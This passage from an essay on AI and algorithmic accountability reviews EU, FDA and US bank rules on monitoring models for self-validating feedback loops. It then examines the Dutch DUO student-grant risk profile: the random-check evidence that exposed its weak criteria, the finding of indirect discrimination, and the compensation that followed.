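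Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, they have to collect performance data, which may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. Those sources could include a random sample or a public survey, but providers don't have to use either. Police forces don't have to supply sensitive operational data, so the provider of a predictive policing system may lack some of the most relevant records.

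The monitoring rules have also become softer. The original Act set a deadline of February 2026 for a binding template for monitoring plans. Lawmakers have replaced this with guidance due by September 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, which prints the old and new wording together.

As of late 2026, the main duties don't yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including those used in credit, education, employment and law enforcement. Article 15 will apply to these uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Until then, there is little to monitor, because the monitoring duty is meant to check compliance with Article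 15 and related requirements.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to help assess someone's involvement in a crime if verifiable facts already link that person to it. The ban doesn't generally cover forecasts about places, so it normally wouldn't apply to a system like PredPol's.

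### Platforms, medical devices and banks

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these companies must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks from recommender systems, and take steps to reduce them. They must also have an outside firm audit their compliance. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a company for more than ten years in a row. However, the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

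The DSA's rules on research may be more useful for finding loops. Researchers who are independent of commercial interests can apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's internal data, under detailed rules in force since October 2025. Those rules list the results of A/B tests among the data that researchers might request. In an A/B test, a company shows randomly chosen users different versions of its service, so the results can include the kind of outside evidence needed for a correction. But researchers can't make a platform run a new experiment or measure an outcome it has ignored, such as users' hostility towards supporters of another party.

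In December 2025, the European Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. One of the three grounds was that X had obstructed researchers' access to public data. The decision may help outside researchers, but it didn't concern the effects of X's recommendations.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as a device. A manufacturer that significantly changes its device normally has to apply again. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can instead approve a plan for future changes along with the device. In guidance it completed in December 2024, the FDA recommended that such a plan describe each intended change, its risks, and how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model.

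The FDA also recommended keeping test data separate from training data. This doesn't break a loop, because an earlier version of the model may have influenced the treatment of patients in both sets. The FDA can ask for a controlled trial before it approves a device, and can order follow-up studies of some devices on the market. It could use those powers to support an experiment, though neither specifically targets feedback loops. Some software that advises doctors falls outside the FDA's authority.

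American bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models among the documents they withdrew. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps a principle called "effective challenge", under which experts should examine each model critically. These experts should be independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. They can be the bank's own employees.

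These experts would mainly test a model through "outcomes analysis", which compares its outputs with what happened. The guidance suggests adjusting or rebuilding a model if persistent gaps appear, but a self-validating loop leaves no gap. It also suggests comparing the model with other models, but this would miss a mistake that all of them had learned from similar loans. The guidance is mainly about financial risks to the bank. If a bank refuses good borrowers, their loss matters under this approach only to the extent that it costs the bank money.

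Banks don't have to follow the guidance. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. The guidance mostly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of AI models, including generative AI and agents.

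| Rules | Do they require evidence independent of the model? | Can anyone order randomisation or a holdout group? | Must operators record outcomes for unselected cases? | Is the checker independently funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No, though providers may use it | No express power | No | Mostly no; providers largely check themselves |
| EU Digital Services Act | No, though researchers can request existing test results | No express power | No | Auditors no; approved researchers yes |
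| FDA plans for changing medical AI | They recommend separate test data, which an earlier version may have influenced | Possibly, through trials before approval or follow-up studies | No general duty | Partly; manufacturers do the tests, and the FDA gets some of its money from industry fees |
| US bank model guidance | No | No | No | No; the bank employs or hires the experts |

The column on unselected cases matters most for lending. American mortgage lenders must report many of the applications they refuse, but those reports can't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

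### The Dutch student-grant checks

Outside evidence has ended at least one selection system, although nobody collected it under any of these rules. Dutch students get a larger grant if they live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to help decide which of these students to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. The profile gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students, and those whose address was closer to their parents'.

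Staff then chose students from the list to investigate, and contractors visited those students' homes. If DUO concluded that a student didn't live at the registered address, it reclaimed the money and could also impose a fine.

DUO's figures made its selection of students for checks look very good. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) reports that checks on the selected students found misuse in 38.9 percent of cases in 2014 and 35.3 percent in 2019. When DUO checked students at random, it found misuse in only 3.6 percent of 387 cases in 2014 and 3.8 percent of 293 cases in 2017. Checks on selected students were about ten times as likely to find misuse as random ones.

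In June 2023, journalists published a survey of lawyers who had defended students in these cases. Of the 70 lawyers they approached, 32 shared information about 376 court cases, 367 of which involved a student with a migrant background, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). This was weak statistical evidence, because students who go to court may differ from others whom DUO checked. But the education minister responded almost immediately by suspending the profile and allowing only random checks until further notice, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*.

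DUO then commissioned Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation, to examine the selection. Its researchers used the two random samples to test the profile's criteria one by one. They found no consistent link between misuse and either age or type of education. Distance was related to misuse, but mainly at particular distances. The education ministry, Ministerie van OCW, adds in an annex that the link with distance appeared in 2014 but not in 2017, and seemed to hold only for students in higher education.

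Only the random checks could have shown this, and the first ones were nine years old when the journalists published their survey. DUO had compared the overall misuse rate in the random checks with its own results, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that the agency had ever investigated the profile for bias.

DUO didn't record students' migration background, so the national statistics office matched the records of more than 300,000 students with data on where they and their parents were born. It released only group totals, which Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses. In the 2014 data, the profile rated students with a non-European background as high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin, and staff selected them for a home visit 6.2 times as often. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the profile produced its scores, possibly because of instructions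 such as one that exempted shared student houses from visits.

Non-European students were also three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. That is only about half the ratio for selection, so visits to them probably found misuse more often than visits to Dutch students did. This hit rate covers only the students DUO chose to visit and assumes the visitors' conclusions were correct, yet anyone who judged the selection by it would have thought DUO was right to concentrate on non-European students.

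Algorithm Audit describes a "magnifying glass" effect, in which DUO recorded a lot of misuse among non-European students largely because it checked them so much. Those records could make the selection that produced them look justified, whether or not these students misused the grant more often. There is no evidence that DUO used the records to update the profile.

The random samples were too small to show whether misuse rates differed between the groups. About 22 percent of recipients in 2014 had a non-European background, so a random sample of 387 would include about 85 of them. At the average rate, only three of those would have misused the grant. DUO would need to check roughly 1,500 students, half from each group, to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a misuse rate of 6 percent in one group from 3 percent in the other.

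### What the evidence changed

The uncertainty about misuse did not justify the profile. Under EU law, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The government could not show that the profile was appropriate, because the random samples had failed to support two of the three criteria and DUO had no other validated research. The government apologised in March 2024.

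In October 2024, a court in Overijssel excluded the evidence from one student's home visit because discriminatory selection had led to the visit. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled DUO's decision. The following month, the education minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment order that had resulted from the selection since 2012. The minister's letter to parliament, *Studiefinanciering* (Ministerie van OCW, 2024), estimated that this would affect about 10,000 students and cost just over €47 million, excluding administration. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) puts the whole compensation plan at €61 million.

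The minister acknowledged that students who had deliberately cheated would get their money back too. Nobody could tell them apart from the others years later, because the only evidence came from visits that the courts were likely to disregard. DUO began repaying students in September 2025. According to Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), the ministry aims to finish compensating students for other damage in 2030.

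The profile might have escaped the newer rules on AI, even though a simple points system can cause much the same harm as a neural network. The profile was a fixed formula written by people, and Algorithm Audit states that it used neither machine learning nor AI. Holstege and colleagues nevertheless list the AI Act among the laws that prohibit this type of profiling. Even if they are right, the Act's duty on feedback loops would not apply, because the profile didn't learn. The American bank guidance also excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it.

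### Which institutions could act?

In the Dutch case, no single institution had the authority, data and expertise to correct the selection. The journalists could draw attention to a pattern but not measure it, and the statistics office, which could measure it, had no power over DUO.

Regulators and ministers have the strongest powers to stop a system, but they often learn about problems late. DataGuidance reports that the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the criteria in DUO's profile rested on "experience and common sense", without objective justification. DUO had already stopped using the profile by then. A regulator could act much earlier if the law let it require continuing random sampling as a condition of using a high-risk model. DUO is a public agency, so the minister could simply order it to carry out random checks, but regulators would need clearer powers to order a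 private company to do the same.

State auditors can gain access to public agencies, as the GAO's work on American tax audits shows, but they can usually only recommend changes. Their findings also depend on what they set out to examine. In October 2021, DUO asked the Dutch government's internal audit service to examine privacy safeguards in the grant checks. The work started a year later and the report arrived in September 2023, according to Ministerie van OCW. By then, the journalists' story had ended the selection. An audit of privacy safeguards wouldn't normally test whether age predicts misuse.

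The Dutch statistics office made a large difference, though such offices are less prominent in debates about AI. The accounting firm PwC had also studied the checks for the ministry, but it used figures on migration background by postcode and could conclude only that DUO had plausibly over-checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants. The statistics office's matched records showed at which steps the disparity arose and how large it was. Statistical offices also run their own surveys, for instance of crime victims, whose results don't depend on where a model sends the police. But they generally know more about who people are than about how a different decision would have turned out. The Dutch office, for example, had no independent record of which students had misused the grant.

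Courts can annul decisions and make an agency justify its methods, but they normally see one person's case at a time. Dutch court rulings mentioned DUO's criteria as early as 2013. Erasmus Magazine reports that DUO was losing about one in four of these cases by 2023, yet the agency kept using the profile. The pattern became visible only when journalists combined the experience of 32 lawyers. After that, the legal reasoning in one case put every similar decision in doubt.

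Outside researchers can look for such patterns without waiting for someone to sue. Holstege and colleagues note that these researchers often have trouble getting data, and that people disagree about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Publishing how a system works doesn't solve these problems. DUO's criteria had been public since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that parliament, journalists, lawyers or campaigners had warned DUO of possible bias. But the minister later accepted in a letter that DUO and the ministry had failed to respond properly to earlier signals, so there may have been warnings that the auditors didn't see.

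Evaluators of advanced AI, such as METR, often depend on developers for access. The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office evaluate general-purpose models itself and appoint independent experts to help. Testing a model before release can reveal dangerous abilities or a tendency to manipulate people, but it can't show how millions of users will change after months of use. To measure that, a developer would have to keep some randomly chosen users on a different version of the model and let an evaluator see the results. None of the rules in the table gives an evaluator the right to demand this.

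For a public agency, the most workable arrangement may be for a regulator to order a random sample and for a statistical office to draw it and keep the results. The random audits of American taxpayers come close, but the tax authority runs them itself and can shrink the sample when money is short. Private lending is harder to sample this way, because somebody has to bear the losses on test loans. A regulator could have lenders share the cost and the results, so that no bank pays for evidence that its competitors use for free.

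### Objections to compulsory checks

Checks cost money, and small operators would find them hardest to afford. The precision of a random sample depends mostly on its own size, not the population's. A sample of 680 students is a minor burden for an agency with 250,000 grants but would be nearly a quarter of the cases at one with 3,000. Small operators that use the same product could pool their samples, although a pooled result might hide a problem at one of them. For DUO, at least, the cost of checking looks small next to the cost of reversing its decisions. It had already paid for 680 random checks that could have exposed the weak criteria years earlier.

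Random checks intrude on the privacy of people whom nobody suspects. More than 96 percent of the students in DUO's random samples had done nothing wrong. DUO has since tried a milder check, asking randomly chosen students to send a document such as a rental contract. Ministerie van OCW reports that many students complied and that these checks will become permanent. DUO then needs to visit a student's home only if the documents leave doubt.

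The other problem is that testing for discrimination usually requires sensitive data. European privacy law restricts collecting data on ethnicity. The AI Act allows an exception where it is strictly necessary for detecting bias, but Holstege and colleagues describe the legal position as uncertain. The Dutch solution was to keep the sensitive data at the statistics office, which released only rounded figures for groups of more than ten people.

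Holstege and colleagues also tested a method that needs no data on ethnicity. It repeatedly divides students into clusters to find the groups that the profile most often rated high-risk. The cluster with the highest rate contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, matching the groups that the official figures had shown to be disadvantaged. An auditor could use this method to decide where to look first. It can show that the profile treated some students differently, but not whether those students misused the grant more often.

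People may also learn to avoid the checks. A student who knew DUO's criteria, for example, could have registered at an address further from home. Random selection is hard to avoid because it has no pattern to learn. The bigger risk is that operators will manipulate the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected an official test. A bank that knew which applications an auditor would examine could handle those with special care, so the auditor should reveal the sample only after the bank has made its decisions.

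Operators can also choose a measure that makes their model look better. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the AI Act leaves the choice of accuracy measure to the provider, and a model may look more robust under some measures than others.

Auditors may adopt the operator's measures without meaning to. Algorithm Audit calls DUO's profile "effective", and explains in a footnote that it uses the word as DUO did, to mean better than random checks at finding misuse. Its researchers also tested the criteria, but a less thorough auditor could have stopped at the tenfold difference. DUO's own review in 2019, for example, looked for direct discrimination after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. It correctly concluded that the profile didn't use ethnicity, but apparently never asked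 whether the criteria discriminated indirectly.

Paying auditors from public funds would make them less dependent on the operator, but wouldn't guarantee that they ask the right question. DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit, which still produced damaging findings. Algorithm Audit had help from a statistics office that didn't depend on DUO, and the government sent its results to parliament. A law that specified the question in advance, for instance by requiring operators to test each criterion on a random sample, would give auditors less room to choose an easier one.

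### Withdrawing a system instead of repairing it

DUO's case also shows why withdrawing a model can be better than repairing it. The agency stopped using the profile within days of the journalists' story, long before anyone knew exactly what was wrong with it. Repairing it would have taken at least until the audits were finished, and students would have faced more home visits and fines in the meantime. Withdrawal is easiest to justify when mistakes do serious harm and a tolerable alternative is immediately available.

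But at the 2014 rates, random checks would investigate about 2,700 honest students for every 100 cases of misuse they found, compared with about 160 under the old selection. Random checks spread that burden evenly instead of concentrating it on one group. They also make catching cheats much more expensive, and some students may be more willing to cheat if they think DUO is unlikely to check them.

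Withdrawing only the model can also leave the larger problem in place. If DUO had dropped the profile but let staff keep choosing whom to visit under the same instructions, it would have kept the step that added most to the disparity. The minister avoided this by suspending the whole selection process. A bank that replaced its credit model with loan officers who had learned from the same records might well keep refusing the same applicants.

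For some uses, there may be no acceptable way to get the evidence needed to correct a model. Testing a system that predicts who will commit a crime could mean sending police to the homes of randomly chosen people. The AI Act's ban makes such a test unnecessary for the systems it covers, because they are illegal to use even if accurate. A ban like this depends on a judgement that people shouldn't be treated as suspects because of their profile, which better data wouldn't change.

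An operator that withdraws a model and later wants a new one still needs outside evidence. DUO has used random checks since June 2023 and hopes to introduce a new process during the 2026–27 academic year. It is also working on a new risk model, but Ministerie van OCW reports that a shortage of clean, reliable data is holding up its validation. Random checks supply such data slowly: if about 3.7 percent of students misuse the grant, DUO would have to check some 13,500 of them to find 500 cases. DUO is also preparing to analyse records of past checks, but most of those came from the old selection. Because visitors used to skip shared student houses, the old records contain almost nothing about how often students there misused the grant.
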